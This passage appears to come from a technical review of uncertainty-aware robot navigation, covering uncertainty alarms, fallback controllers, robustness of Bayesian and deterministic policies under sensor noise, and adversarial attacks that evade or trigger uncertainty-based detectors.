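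A change in conditions breaks exchangeability. Suppose the excesses in the calibration building are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the threshold is 0.9. If the wallpaper in a new building adds 0.3 to every score, every segment that would have had an excess above 0.6 sets off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 40%. If the new building instead lowers every score by 0.3, false alarms disappear, but failures that would have scored between 0.9 and 1.2 go unnoticed.

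An uncertainty alarm is most useful in unfamiliar conditions, where the guarantee no longer applies. A score above the threshold is still evidence that conditions differ from those of the calibration runs, though the difference may be harmless. Recalibrating with successful runs in the new building would restore the guarantee there, but the robot would have to make those runs under supervision.

### Backing away and asking for help

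After an alarm, InFeR uses a heatmap to find which part of the image contributed most to the score. If the unfamiliar part is on the right, the robot turns left, and vice versa. Otherwise, it backs up by replaying its recent commands in reverse. If the score stays high after a set number of attempts, the robot stops and requests human help.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a Spot robot, with 20 trials for each kind of failure. They compared it with a version that had the same alarm but chose its recovery moves at random. These are the results for the better of their two policies:

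| Failure | Correct response, with heatmap | Correct response, random moves |
|---|---|---|
| Black camera images | 100% | 100% |
| Dead end | 95% | 75% |
| Clutter with a nearby way out | 75% | 55% |
| Person suddenly close | 85% | 55% |

For black images and dead ends, the correct response was to ask for help. The informed and random versions used the same detector, so comparing them isolates the value of locating the problem. When a person was suddenly close, both versions detected 18 of the 20 cases, but the informed version recovered in 17 of them and the random version in 11. A signal that shows where the problem is can therefore be much more useful than one that only gives its size.

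When the camera images were black, the robot asked for help five seconds after the alarm, because it first had to use up its recovery attempts. These attempts replay old commands in reverse, which could be dangerous near stairs or people. Reversing is safe only if nothing has moved in behind the robot, which the robot could not see because its cameras covered only 140 degrees in front. If the cameras fail completely, stopping at once and asking for help would usually be better.

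In RE-MOVE, a method by Chakraborty and colleagues, the robot's main response to uncertainty is to ask for help. It monitors the disagreement within an ensemble and uses Bayesian change-point detection, a statistical test for a sudden shift in a series of values, to decide when to ask. A person then describes what the robot should do, and a language model such as GPT-3.5 converts the description into a sequence of numbered actions. Because the test looks for a jump, the usual level of uncertainty does not matter, but the test may miss a fault present from the start, such as a dirty scanner.

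They tested the method in a large room with a wheeled robot and a laser scanner. The classical comparison was the Dynamic Window Approach (DWA), a planner that searches the speeds and turning rates the robot can reach within a short time:

| Success rate | Open routes available | Tablecloth, with a way around | Tablecloth, no way around |
|---|---|---|---|
| DWA | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Policy without feedback | 40% | 30% | 10% |
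| Policy with feedback | 100% | 90% | 80% |

When there was an open route, the classical planner, DWA, succeeded at least as often as the policy with human help. Help was decisive only when the robot had to drive through the cloth, which appears solid to the laser. DWA failed there because it used the same misleading scan. When the robot could go around the cloth, the policy with help took a path 13.5% shorter than DWA's but succeeded slightly less often, which Chakraborty and colleagues attribute to errors in estimating uncertainty and converting instructions.

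Much of the improvement comes from the person's ability to recognise a tablecloth. As with Flögel's switch, a simpler trigger might have worked just as well. A robot that asked for help whenever its laser detected an obstacle within a metre would also have asked at the tablecloth, though probably at many ordinary obstacles too.

### When stopping is unsafe

A robot that stops to wait for help must be somewhere safe to stop. Flögel and colleagues chose ORCA over slowing down because slowing is not always safe when people move fast. Suppose a robot moving at 0.5 m/s needs another 0.4 m to clear the path of a hospital cart. The cart is 3 m away and moving at 2 m/s, so it arrives in 1.5 seconds. The robot would clear the path in 0.8 seconds if it continued, but if it braked at 0.5 m/s², it would stop after 0.25 m with its rear still 0.15 m inside the cart's path.

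Stopping is a good default for a slow robot among stationary obstacles or attentive people, but a bad one in a doorway, on a crossing or in front of a vehicle that cannot brake in time. A walking robot cannot stop halfway through a jump. The fallback therefore has to depend on where the robot is and how things around it are moving, as well as how uncertain the policy is.

### A fallback with its own sensors

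Rana's classical controller worked in the narrow corridor because the laser scan was accurate and only the policy could not handle the situation. If the scanner had failed, the controller would have failed too. For example, if a broken beam reports its maximum range, the potential-field controller treats that direction as open space and steers into the obstacle. Rana and colleagues describe the controller as reliably collision-free, but this can hold only while the scan is correct.

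The four-legged robot in *PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) can fall back on walking without its depth camera, which it normally uses to see the ground ahead. When the images become unreliable, a gate removes the visual features from the policy's input, and the robot walks using only its joint positions, body rotation and other internal measurements. It can do this because the researchers hid the terrain information in 40% of the training episodes on ordinary ground, so the policy had to learn to walk without it.

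The gate is a small network whose inputs include an estimated variance for the visual features. It learns from labels that mark when the simulator corrupted the images. An open gate closes when its score falls below 0.5 and reopens only at 0.8. With strong corruption in simulation, the robot crossed the following shares of terrain segments:

| Terrain | No training without vision | Training without vision, no gate | Full method |
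|---|---|---|---|
| Rough flat ground | 0% | 96% | 100% |
| Uphill | 0% | 79% | 99% |
| Downhill | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| Upstairs | 0% | 73% | 95% |
| Downstairs | 0% | 91% | 100% |

Most of the improvement came from learning to walk without vision, and the gate added 4 to 22 percentage points. The version without the gate also lacked the variance estimate, so the table does not separate their contributions. A gate trained on the same labels but without the variance might have worked as well.

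The gate missed about 3% of corrupted steps when the kind of corruption had been used in training, but 24% when it was new, such as stripes and patches that resembled reflections. Its AUROC on the new kinds was still 0.995, but the shift in conditions had made the threshold unsuitable, as in the conformal example.

On the real robot, covering the camera caused no failures in five trials at each speed, on flat ground or on stairs. Blurring the images by mixing each frame with earlier ones caused more failures. On stairs, the robot succeeded in three of five trials at 0.5 m/s and two of five at 1 m/s. A blurred image still looks like stairs, only slightly out of date, which may be why the gate handled it less well than a blank one. The fallback lets the robot climb ordinary stairs by feel but not jump a gap, so Wang and colleagues tested the corrupted images only on terrain that the robot could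 cross without vision.

The other fallbacks depend more heavily on the sensors that may have caused the alarm:

| Method | What takes over | Information it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Flögel and colleagues | ORCA | Estimated positions of people |
| Rana and colleagues | Potential-field controller | The same laser scan |
| Feng and colleagues | Learned recovery policy | The same laser-based map |
| Wang and colleagues, InFeR | Turning or backing up, then a person | The same cameras, until a person helps |
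| Chakraborty and colleagues | A person's instructions | The person's view of the scene |
| Wang and colleagues, PROOF | Walking without vision | Joint and body-motion sensors |

The laser-based map of Feng and colleagues offers partial protection. It marks unobserved areas as unsafe and does not treat an invalid laser reading as evidence of free space, so a missing reading makes the robot more careful. A reading that is wrong but valid, such as one that arrives late, would still cause errors in the policy, the risk score and the recovery policy at once.

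A robot could switch to a classical controller in an unfamiliar corridor, or to a different sensor when its scanner is failing. It can't reliably choose between these fallbacks from uncertainty estimates alone, because in Flögel's measurements sensor noise and unfamiliar scenes each raised both kinds of uncertainty. The robot therefore needs other evidence of a sensor fault. It could compare the laser with a depth camera, or check whether the measured distance to a wall shrinks at the rate implied by its wheel speed.

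## Sensor noise: uncertainty-aware policies against deterministic ones

Bockrath and colleagues report that Trust-Nav keeps almost all of its reward under heavy sensor noise, while its deterministic counterpart, Det-Nav, loses a large part. Trust-Nav has no uncertainty threshold or fallback, so its robot never responds to high uncertainty. If the reported results are right, a policy with distributions for weights drives more robustly even when nothing monitors its uncertainty. The results favour Trust-Nav, but probably not because of its uncertainty estimate.

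### Trust-Nav's rewards under Gaussian noise

Both policies trained on clean input and then drove 200 runs at each noise level. The noise level is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise on inputs scaled between 0 and 1:

| Noise level | Trust-Nav, average reward | Det-Nav, average reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 916.3 | 836.9 | 79 |
| 0.001 | 915.3 | 832.7 | 83 |
| 0.1 | 913.6 | 825.6 | 88 |
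| 0.2 | 913.4 | 812.4 | 101 |
| 0.3 | 913.1 | 774.1 | 139 |
| 0.4 | 912.9 | 734.5 | 178 |
| 0.5 | 911.4 | 682.9 | 228 |

Trust-Nav's reward falls by 0.5% from the lowest noise level to the highest, and Det-Nav's falls by 18%. The paper's text, however, gives Det-Nav's drop as 14% under noise and 18% under attack.

Noise of 0.0001 is practically no noise, so Trust-Nav's 79-point lead in the top row shows that it drives better in clean conditions. That lead accounts for about a third of the gap at the highest noise level. The other 149 points, a large difference, are the evidence for robustness.

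However, nearly all of this difference appears at noise levels that a working range sensor would not produce. If an input of 1 stands for 5 m, a level of 0.1 is a typical error of 50 cm, and 0.5 is one of 2.5 m. Even at 0.1, Det-Nav loses only 1.3% of its reward. A laser error of 1% of the range would correspond to a level of at most 0.01. The experiment did not include that level, but judging by the neighbouring rows, it would probably not have affected either policy much.

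Some of the figures are inconsistent. In six cases the maximum reward is lower than the average, which is impossible if both come from the same runs. At a noise level of 0.4, for example, Trust-Nav has a maximum of 909.8 and an average of 912.9. Det-Nav also averages 879.0 under the weakest attack, which is 42 points more than under the weakest noise (top row). The two should have similarly small effects, and the printed error margins are only about 5 points. Something other than noise therefore changes Det-Nav's reward by about half of Trust-Nav's initial lead.

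The paper also says that rewards in the noise-free test rise "as training progresses". It says elsewhere that the noise tests came after training, but if the policies were still learning during those tests, they could have adapted to the noise.

### What a lost point of reward means

Bockrath and colleagues report only rewards, not collision or success rates, and the average reward could be the same for a dangerous robot as for a cautious one that turns too often. Their reward has no term for reaching a goal, and a step straight ahead earns 1.1 more than a turn with the same map uncertainty. Det-Nav's loss of 154 points could therefore come from 140 extra turns in a run of 1,500 steps, with no extra collisions. If a collision ends the run, the loss could also come from about one run in six crashing almost immediately.

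Trust-Nav's loss of 5 points is equally ambiguous. It could come from four or five extra turns per run, or from one early crash in 200 runs. Having only one crash would be an excellent result under such heavy noise, but we can't tell from the reward whether that is what happened.

### The variance does not change the preferred action

In Trust-Nav's moment propagation, the mean of each layer's output depends only on the means of its inputs and weights. In the earlier worked example, raising the variance of each weight from 0.01 to 1 would increase the output variance but leave the mean at zero. The activation functions don't change this, because the straight-line approximation computes the output mean by applying the function to the input mean, without using the variance.

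A network with fixed weights equal to Trust-Nav's mean weights would therefore produce the same action as Trust-Nav's mean action for each scan. The variance affects the robot only by randomizing its actions. This might occasionally free a stuck robot, but it is unlikely to raise rewards consistently.

Bockrath and colleagues attribute Trust-Nav's robustness to its propagation of uncertainty. The formulas suggest instead that training left Trust-Nav with mean weights that are less sensitive to noise. The different learning rates and the prior's pull on the weights may have contributed. Luck may have too, since the paper does not state how many training runs each policy had. A simple check would be to copy Trust-Nav's mean weights into an ordinary network and repeat the noise test. If that network still scored about 911 at the highest noise level, the variance would be unnecessary for robust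 driving, although it might still be useful as an alarm.

### How regularisation reduces sensitivity to noise

Regularisation is any change to training that discourages a network from fitting its data in fragile ways. Suppose a linear unit has inputs x and weights w and should output y. If training adds independent noise n with variance τ² to each input, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-w^\top(x+n))^2\right] = (y-w^\top x)^2 + \tau^2\sum_i w_i^2$$

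If training instead uses dropout on the inputs with rate p, the expected squared error is

$$(y-w^\top x)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i w_i^2x_i^2$$

Both methods add a penalty on large weights, as Trust-Nav's prior does.

Suppose four neighbouring laser beams all measure the distance to the same flat wall, and the unit should output that distance. Any weights that add up to 1 fit the clean data perfectly. One solution gives a single beam a weight of 1 and ignores the others, so a 5 cm error in that beam becomes a 5 cm error in the output. Another gives each beam a weight of 0.25. If the beams have independent errors of typically 5 cm, the output error is typically 2.5 cm. Training on clean data does not favour the second solution, but either penalty is four times smaller for it.

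The unit in this example becomes more robust without estimating any uncertainty. A deterministic policy can gain the same advantage if its training includes noise, dropout or weight decay, which penalises the squared weights directly. But the averaging works only when several inputs carry the same information. If a thin chair leg shows up in only one beam, the other beams cannot correct that beam's error.

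Regularisation can also make a policy react too weakly. Suppose a unit should reproduce a single reading whose variance is 1, and training adds noise with a variance of 0.25. With this noise, the weight with the lowest expected error is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, so on clean readings the unit responds 20% less than it should.

### Dropout without an alarm

Flögel and colleagues tested the effect of dropout in training separately from their switch to a classical controller. They trained 15 policies with each method in each of three scenes, then ran every policy 200 times in all three. One scene staged encounters on a circle, another had people cross a circle, and the last used random starting points and goals. These are the policies that trained in the random scene, with the percentage of runs that reached the goal followed by the percentage that ended in a collision:

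| Training method | Staged encounters | Circle crossing | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 68.0 / 5.6 | 68.4 / 8.6 | 80.4 / 2.4 |
| PPO with dropout | 91.7 / 2.4 | 86.7 / 8.1 | 90.2 / 3.3 |
| Variance output, no variance penalty | 0 / 0.4 | 0 / 0.1 | 0 / 0.1 |
| Variance output and penalty | 58.5 / 2.2 | 53.5 / 3.3 | 59.5 / 1.2 |
| Variance output, penalty and dropout | 99.5 / 0.3 | 97.5 / 2.4 | 99.4 / 0.5 |

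The remaining runs timed out. The policies in the middle row almost never hit anybody, but only because they failed to learn the task and timed out in nearly every run. Collision rates reported alone can therefore be as misleading as rewards.

Adding dropout to plain PPO raised the success rate in all nine combinations of training and test scene. It also reduced collisions in seven of them, including five of the six with an unfamiliar test scene. This comparison isolates the effect of dropout well because both versions used the same tuned settings.

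Part of the improvement could come from more reliable training. An average success rate of 80% might mean that every policy succeeds in 80% of its runs, or that three of the 15 policies learned nothing and the rest always succeed. But dropout also seems to improve generalisation, because it helped more in unfamiliar scenes than in familiar ones. For policies trained on the circle crossing, the success rate rose by 12 percentage points in that scene, 38 in the staged encounters and 23 in the random scene. Policies trained on the other two scenes showed the same pattern, though the gains were small for those trained on staged encounters.

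Without dropout, using a variance that depends on the observation, together with its penalty, lowered the success rate below that of plain PPO in eight of the nine combinations. With dropout, adding the variance output and its penalty raised the success rate in eight combinations and left it unchanged in the ninth. Flögel and colleagues suggest that the variance lets the robot explore more in difficult encounters and less in easy ones. This benefit also arises during training, so the robot doesn't have to act on its uncertainty afterwards to gain from it.

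These tests used unfamiliar scenes without added sensor noise. They support regularisation as an explanation for better policies in general, but they do not show how much of Trust-Nav's noise resistance comes from it.

### Learned policies that resist noise without an uncertainty signal

Some policies seem to tolerate noise they weren't trained on. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *Distributed Non-Communicating Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Map-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained groups of small robots in a noise-free simulator to avoid each other. One policy received the raw laser distances, and another received a grid map built from them, with 10 cm cells. They then added increasing Gaussian noise to the laser distances in two scenes, one with 12 robots and one with 10.

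Chen and colleagues report that both learned policies were resilient to noise, while the success rate of NH-ORCA, a version of the classical ORCA method for wheeled robots, fell sharply. NH-ORCA was tested with noise in the other robots' positions and velocities rather than in the laser distances, so its results are not directly comparable with those of the learned policies. The learned policies' resilience is more relevant here because neither estimated its own uncertainty.

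The grid may explain some of this resilience. If an obstacle's edge is equally likely to lie anywhere within a 10 cm cell, a 2 cm error moves it into a neighbouring cell only one time in five. However, the policy that used raw distances was also resilient, so the network itself must have tolerated some error too.

*Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues, 2024) tested much stronger noise. A simulated robot took 20 laser distances as input and drove to a goal in a 10-by-10 m maze. The simulator added Gaussian errors on a scale of up to 5 m inside a randomly placed square zone. With a zone 7 m wide, the success rate of PPO fell from 83.0% to 35.2%. The success rate of TD3, whose actor outputs a single action instead of a distribution, fell from 87.2% to 51.4%. Deterministic policies can therefore fail badly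 under noise, as Det-Nav's results suggest, but two of them can differ by 16 percentage points in success rate under the same noise.

### Training with noise can make a robot reckless

Wisniewski and colleagues also trained policies with noise zones 3 m wide. For PPO, this raised the success rate in the 7 m zones to 54.0%, but lowered it to 68.0% in the clean maze. In a separate set of 100 runs per condition, they recorded how each run ended:

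| PPO policy and test | Reached the goal | Crashed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training, clean maze | 79 | 21 | 0 |
| Clean training, 7 m noise zone | 26 | 24 | 50 |
| Training with noise, clean maze | 69 | 31 | 0 |
| Training with noise, 7 m noise zone | 49 | 51 | 0 |

Training with noise nearly doubled successes in the noise zone but more than doubled crashes. The policy trained without noise tended to stay in place when the readings became strange, while the policy trained with noise kept driving.

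The reward explains this behaviour. A robot lost 1 point for a crash and 1 point in total for using all 50 steps, so waiting offered almost no advantage over taking a risk. We can compare the policies by giving each success 1 point and each timeout −1, ignoring the small step penalties in runs that did not time out. If a crash also scores −1, the policy trained with noise does better in the noise zone, averaging −0.02 against −0.48 for the other policy. If a crash scores −10, it does worse, averaging −4.61 against −2.64. The order changes when the crash penalty exceeds about 2.7 times the timeout penalty. For a robot among people, the policy with the lower success rate would probably be the better choice.

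TD3 gained nothing from training with laser noise and generally did worse in every test. Training with noise is therefore not a reliable remedy, although the errors in these experiments were so large that readings inside a zone contained little information to learn from.

In the camera experiments, the zones turned the image completely black. Training with blackouts again helped in some conditions and hurt in others. DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, improved from 73.2% to 80.6% in mazes with a 3 m zone but fell from 90.8% to 86.4% in clean ones. Wisniewski and colleagues then removed all obstacles and put the goal in the middle of a black zone. A PPO policy trained without blackouts stopped when it entered the zone and reached the goal in only 5 of 100 runs. After training with blackouts, it reached the goal in 75, mainly by driving in circles until it found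 the goal. Driving in circles without a working camera would be dangerous in a furnished room.

Training with noise may also weaken an uncertainty alarm. Noise that the policy saw in training should raise its aleatoric estimate instead of its epistemic one, so an alarm based on the epistemic estimate may never go off. Engineers would then have to choose a new signal and threshold.

### Telling the policy that a camera is missing

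A robot can handle a missing sensor much better if its input marks which readings are missing. In *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization*, Rehberg and Alexis (2026) trained a drone policy that accepts one to four depth cameras in different positions. Their software combines the images into a single view around the drone and adds a mask that marks each direction as observed or unobserved. The training reward encourages the drone to fly towards observed space.

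They then switched off one camera during simulated flights and set its part of the mask to unobserved. Each cell gives the success rate followed by the crash rate:

| Cameras at the start | No failure | One camera fails in flight | One camera fewer from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% / 9% | 74% / 15% | 78% / 13% |
| 3 | 91% / 6% | 85% / 10% | 87% / 9% |
| 4 | 94% / 4% | 92% / 5% | 91% / 6% |

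A drone that lost a camera did almost as well as one that never had it, so the sudden failure did little extra harm. Most of the drop in performance came from seeing less. The drone also behaved cautiously without any uncertainty estimate. When its only camera pointed away from the goal, it turned in place to look before flying forward.

The mask improved the success rate only when the network was also trained to reconstruct the view and the mask. The full method, which combined the mask with this reconstruction task, succeeded in 88% of flights, averaged over the different numbers of cameras. The success rate was 76% with neither and 66% with the mask alone, although the mask alone led to slightly fewer crashes. The network apparently had to learn what the mask meant before it could use it well.

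This method works only if the software detects that a camera has failed. If a faulty camera keeps sending plausible but wrong distances, the mask still marks them as observed. An uncertainty estimate might detect such a fault, so the two approaches could complement each other. But for a camera that stops sending data, a mask is simpler and probably more reliable than inferring the failure from the action's variance.

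### Flickering cameras and the value of another sensor

A robot can also rely on another sensor when one fails. Mahzarnia and Jamshidi compared several networks on their two-camera robot, including one with connections copied from a map of the fruit fly's brain. With both cameras off, the fruit fly network reached the goal in 64.6% of runs with the laser scanner and 45.2% without it. When the cameras switched off for half of every four-second cycle, it succeeded in 89.6% of runs with the scanner, compared with 96.6% under normal vision. The best of the three other networks with a scanner succeeded in 73.6% of runs under the same flicker.

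The fly network had never trained with missing sensor input, whereas both standard image networks had. Such training is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of robustness. But because each network was trained only once, and for different numbers of steps, the results can't show that the fly network's wiring caused its robustness.

Collision counts alone are misleading here too. With the scanner on, MobileNet, one of the standard image networks, had fewer collisions when wall textures were unfamiliar (5.3 per run, down from 7.7), but its success rate fell from 86.6% to zero.

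### Attaching uncertainty to parts of the scene

An uncertainty-aware policy could use its uncertainty estimate to discount unreliable readings, which Trust-Nav's mean action does not do. *Uncertainty-Aware Gaussian Map for Vision-Language Navigation* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides uncertainty estimates to a policy that follows written instructions through a building. The system turns colour and depth images into a map of small three-dimensional blobs. It then estimates how much each blob's position, size and meaning (such as whether it belongs to a door) could vary and still fit the images. The policy receives these estimates with the map and learns to use them when choosing its next waypoint.

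Under sensor noise, this design has an advantage over a single variance for the whole action, which cannot show which readings to distrust. If the depth readings are poor in one corner of the room, the uncertainty should rise for the blobs in that corner, and the policy can rely on the rest of the map.

Gao and colleagues report a success rate 2% higher than that of earlier methods on R2R, a standard benchmark for following instructions. Such benchmarks do not measure resistance to sensor noise, and the comparison with earlier methods also includes the effect of the new map.

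They also estimate how uncertain a blob's appearance is, using the Fisher information. They call the appearance uncertain when a small change to the blob would change the reconstructed image a lot. In statistics, however, high Fisher information normally means low uncertainty. If moving a blob by 1 cm changes a pixel by 10 units rather than 1, the image determines the blob's position much more precisely. For the same pixel noise, the smallest possible variance of an unbiased position estimate is 100 times lower. The policy can still learn to use the number correctly, whether high values mean high or low uncertainty. But an engineer who set an alarm to go off at high values might be warned about the best-measured parts of the scene.

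### Where an advantage has appeared

Robots that act on their uncertainty show the clearest advantages under noise. The collision planner of Lütjens and colleagues reduced collisions, as did switching to ORCA in tests by Flögel and colleagues, although the switch still needs to be compared with a simple distance rule. Trust-Nav received more reward than Det-Nav, but it does not act on its uncertainty.

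All three results come from simulation, and in all three the policy trained on clean observations, which favours methods that detect unfamiliar input. None of the comparisons includes a deterministic policy trained with the same noise, which an engineer would probably try first. Wisniewski and colleagues' results show that such a policy might reach the goal more often and still crash more, so the outcome of that comparison is hard to predict.

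### Controls for a fair comparison

To find out what the uncertainty contributes, an experimenter needs several versions of the same policy that differ in one respect at a time:

| Baseline | Changed version | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Plain deterministic policy | The same policy with dropout or weight decay in training | Regularisation |
| Regularised policy | The same policy with noise in training | Experience with noise |
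| Regularised policy | The same policy with an uncertainty signal that changes its actions | The signal and the response together |
| Policy with an uncertainty signal | The same policy with signal values from another run | The timing of the signal |

The bottom row tests whether the robot benefits from being cautious at the right moments or just from being cautious more often. It replaces the robot's uncertainty signal with values from another run, which have the same average and spikes, but the spikes no longer match what the robot is facing. If the robot does equally well with these values, its own uncertainty estimate adds nothing useful.

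Each version also needs several training runs. Suppose the average reward varies between runs with a standard deviation of 40 points, about the size of the unexplained difference between Det-Nav's two nearly clean results. With one run per policy, the difference between two policies would have a standard error of about 57 points, so Trust-Nav's initial lead of 79 would be weak evidence. With five runs each, the standard error would be about 25, and the same lead would be convincing. The 228-point gap at the highest noise level would be convincing even with one run each, but it would not show which difference between the policies caused it.

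The policies should drive through the same scenes, as in the tests by Mahzarnia and Jamshidi, who used the same 500 random seeds for every network. Some scenes are easy and others nearly impossible, so a policy tested on different scenes could score better just because its scenes were easier. Adding test scenes measures the performance of one trained network more precisely, but more training runs are needed to show whether the method would produce another network as good.

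Results should include successes, collisions and timeouts at each noise level, with a row for no noise. They should also give the noise in metres, so that readers can judge whether the robot's sensor could produce it.

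## Adversarial attacks: what the signal catches and what it misses

Random sensor noise disturbs both a policy's command and its uncertainty estimate, with no bias towards either. An attacker can choose the disturbance, and benefits most from one that produces a wrong command with low uncertainty. Bockrath and colleagues tested Trust-Nav under attack, but their attack was not designed to keep the variance low and may even have raised it.

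### Trust-Nav under FGSM

Bockrath and colleagues attacked both trained policies with FGSM at five strengths and drove 200 runs at each. The strength ε is the change to every input, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Attack strength ε | Trust-Nav, average reward | Det-Nav, average reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 918.2 | 879.0 | 39 |
| 0.001 | 917.2 | 868.5 | 49 |
| 0.01 | 916.5 | 863.3 | 53 |
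| 0.05 | 913.7 | 862.2 | 51 |
| 0.1 | 880.3 | 818.4 | 62 |

Trust-Nav loses 4% of its reward from the weakest attack to the strongest, and Det-Nav loses 7%. The paper's text gives these losses as 8% and 18%, which don't match its table. Det-Nav lost 18% under the heaviest Gaussian noise, so the text may mix results from the two tests.

Trust-Nav leads by 62 points at the highest attack strength, but it already led by 39 at a strength of 0.0001, which is practically no attack. Only the other 23 points are evidence that Trust-Nav resists attacks better. That is less than the unexplained 42-point difference between Det-Nav's two nearly clean results, so this evidence is much weaker than the evidence from the noise test.

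The two tests can be compared directly at one level, where FGSM with ε = 0.1 and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 have the same power, apart from any clipping. Between the weakest level of each test and this one, Trust-Nav lost 2.7 points under noise and 37.9 under attack, about 14 times as much. Det-Nav lost about five times as much under attack as under noise.

Trust-Nav lost 33 of its 38 points between strengths of 0.05 and 0.1. For inputs around 0.5, these strengths correspond to signal-to-noise ratios of 20 and 14 decibels. The action variance also rose sharply below 20 decibels, so the safety signal responded at about the strength where this attack began to hurt performance. The attack test stopped at a strength of 0.1, while the noise test continued to five times that level, so we do not know how far Trust-Nav's reward would have fallen under stronger attacks.

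### Why this attack is easy to detect

The attack takes a single step to change the log-likelihood of the robot's action. The printed formula has the wrong sign, as noted earlier, but we assume here that the code correctly lowers the likelihood. The log-likelihood depends on the mean and variance of the action. A larger variance lowers it whenever the action is within one standard deviation of the mean, as the derivative given with Trust-Nav's actor loss shows. If the action is a single Gaussian value, about 68% of samples fall within that range.

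Suppose the standard deviation is 0.1 and the sampled action is 0.05 from the mean. If the attack doubles the standard deviation without changing the mean, the log-likelihood falls by 0.6. The attack achieves its objective and quadruples the variance that a monitor would read, but the robot's preferred action stays the same. Some of the rise in variance under attack may therefore come from the choice of loss. That choice could also make the policy look more robust than it is, because part of each perturbation changes the variance instead of the steering.

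The formula does not guarantee that an attack raises the variance, and an attacker who wanted to avoid an alarm could try to lower it. In the earlier first-layer example with four inputs of 0.5, an attack of strength 0.1 could move the squared input length from 1 to anywhere between 0.64 and 1.44, so it could cut the variance by 36%. If two inputs rise and two fall, the squared length is 1.04, the same as its average under random noise of equal power. The attacker also has to change the command, which limits the choice of attacks, and later layers may alter the effect on the variance.

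### The case for detecting attacks

Uncertainty should plausibly expose attacks, because an attacked input is unlike anything in the training data and a Bayesian network should be unsure about unfamiliar inputs. *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (2017) supports this for image classifiers. Model uncertainty rose with attack strength, and the paper concludes that uncertainty estimates could be used to build effective detectors. But uncertainty behaved very similarly under random Gaussian perturbations, so such a detector might not distinguish an attack from a noisy sensor.

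*Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017) found that dropout networks classified attacked images more accurately than a deterministic network and that their predictive entropy could flag those images. It also notes that some attacks keep the image close to the training data, where the reasoning behind this result no longer holds, and calls for much more research.

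*The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (2018) found counterexamples in which images that looked like the originals fooled Bayesian networks without changing the uncertainty measures.

### Stronger attacks and informed attackers

The most thorough test, *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024), used image classifiers trained with four Bayesian methods. The first two were Monte Carlo dropout and variational inference with independent weights, the kind of approximation that Trust-Nav uses. The third was a variational method that approximates the distribution over the network's outputs rather than its weights. The fourth, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, draws samples that approach the exact posterior, but it is practical only for networks with up to a few hundred thousand weights.

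To score detection, they mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain ones and measured the accuracy on the rest, averaged over rejection rates from 0 to 99%. If every attack succeeds, rejecting images at random scores 50%. A perfect monitor scores about 85%, and one that rejects every clean image first scores about 15%. (The paper gives these limits as 87.5% and 12.5%, which treats a curved relationship as a straight line.) These are the results for handwritten digits:

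| Network | Accuracy, one step | Accuracy, 40 steps | Detection, one step | Detection, 40 steps | Detection, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 21% | 0.6% | 87% | 63% | 60% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 10% | 0.5% | 83% | 25% | 27% |
| Variational, independent weights | 3% | 0.6% | 75% | 35% | 20% |
| Variational, over outputs | 42% | 0.6% | 89% | 39% | 18% |
| Deterministic | 37% | 1.1% | – | – | – |

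Uncertainty was a useful signal under the one-step attack, FGSM, although the scores somewhat overstate its usefulness because some attacked images were still classified correctly. Under a 40-step attack, three of the four monitors did worse than chance because the network was less uncertain about the attacked images than about the clean ones. This attack targeted only accuracy, so an attacker can defeat this kind of monitor without knowing it exists. The results probably differ because one step leaves an image near the boundary between two classes, where the network is unsure, while many steps move it well into the wrong class.

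The informed attacker in the last column also lowered the uncertainty. Detection became much worse for both variational networks and changed little for dropout, where it had already failed. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo kept some ability to detect the informed attack on digits but scored only 41% on images of clothing. Feng and colleagues also found no advantage in using epistemic rather than total uncertainty.

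They then altered unfamiliar images, such as clothing shown to a network trained on digits, to make them look familiar. The score of the variational network with independent weights fell from 84% to 18%. An equivalent attack on a robot would suppress its out-of-distribution warning in an unfamiliar building, where the warning is most needed.

The opposite attack causes false alarms. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) raised a variational network's entropy on ordinary digits until the signal was nearly useless for telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones. An attacker could use this to halt a robot that stops whenever its uncertainty is high. Even if a fallback such as stopping is harmless after an occasional false alarm, it may be dangerous when an attacker chooses when to trigger it.

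These experiments all used image classifiers. A robot makes many decisions in a row, so an attacker may have to succeed at several successive steps, and a monitor could look for inconsistencies between them. But one bad turn can cause a collision. Neither point is a reason to assume that a navigation policy's variance would detect attacks better. Feng and colleagues cite a proof that a reliable detector could be turned into a robust classifier, though doing so would take a lot of computation, so a claim to detect nearly all attacks deserves as much suspicion as a claim to withstand them.

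### Does Bayesian averaging weaken the gradient?

Carbone and colleagues (2020) and Bortolussi and colleagues (2022) argue that Bayesian neural networks resist attacks in the first place because, with unlimited data, the gradient of the network's averaged prediction vanishes for inputs that resemble the training data.

In the earlier example, two laser beams always gave the same reading in training, so the data didn't determine how the network should respond when the readings differed. One plausible set of weights might respond to the difference with a slope of 2 and another with a slope of −2. An attacker could exploit either network alone, but their average has a slope of zero, so a gradient attack on the average has no direction in which to push the difference.

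The experiments seemed to confirm this. Networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reportedly classified 97% of digits correctly under a 40-step attack, and variational networks 94%. Feng and colleagues examined the code and found that it averaged the gradients of separate networks when it should have attacked their average prediction. It also twice applied the function that converts scores into probabilities, and large scores caused numerical overflow that set many gradients to zero, which left the attack with no direction to follow even though a harmful one existed. With these errors corrected, the accuracies fell to 2.2% and 0.07%.

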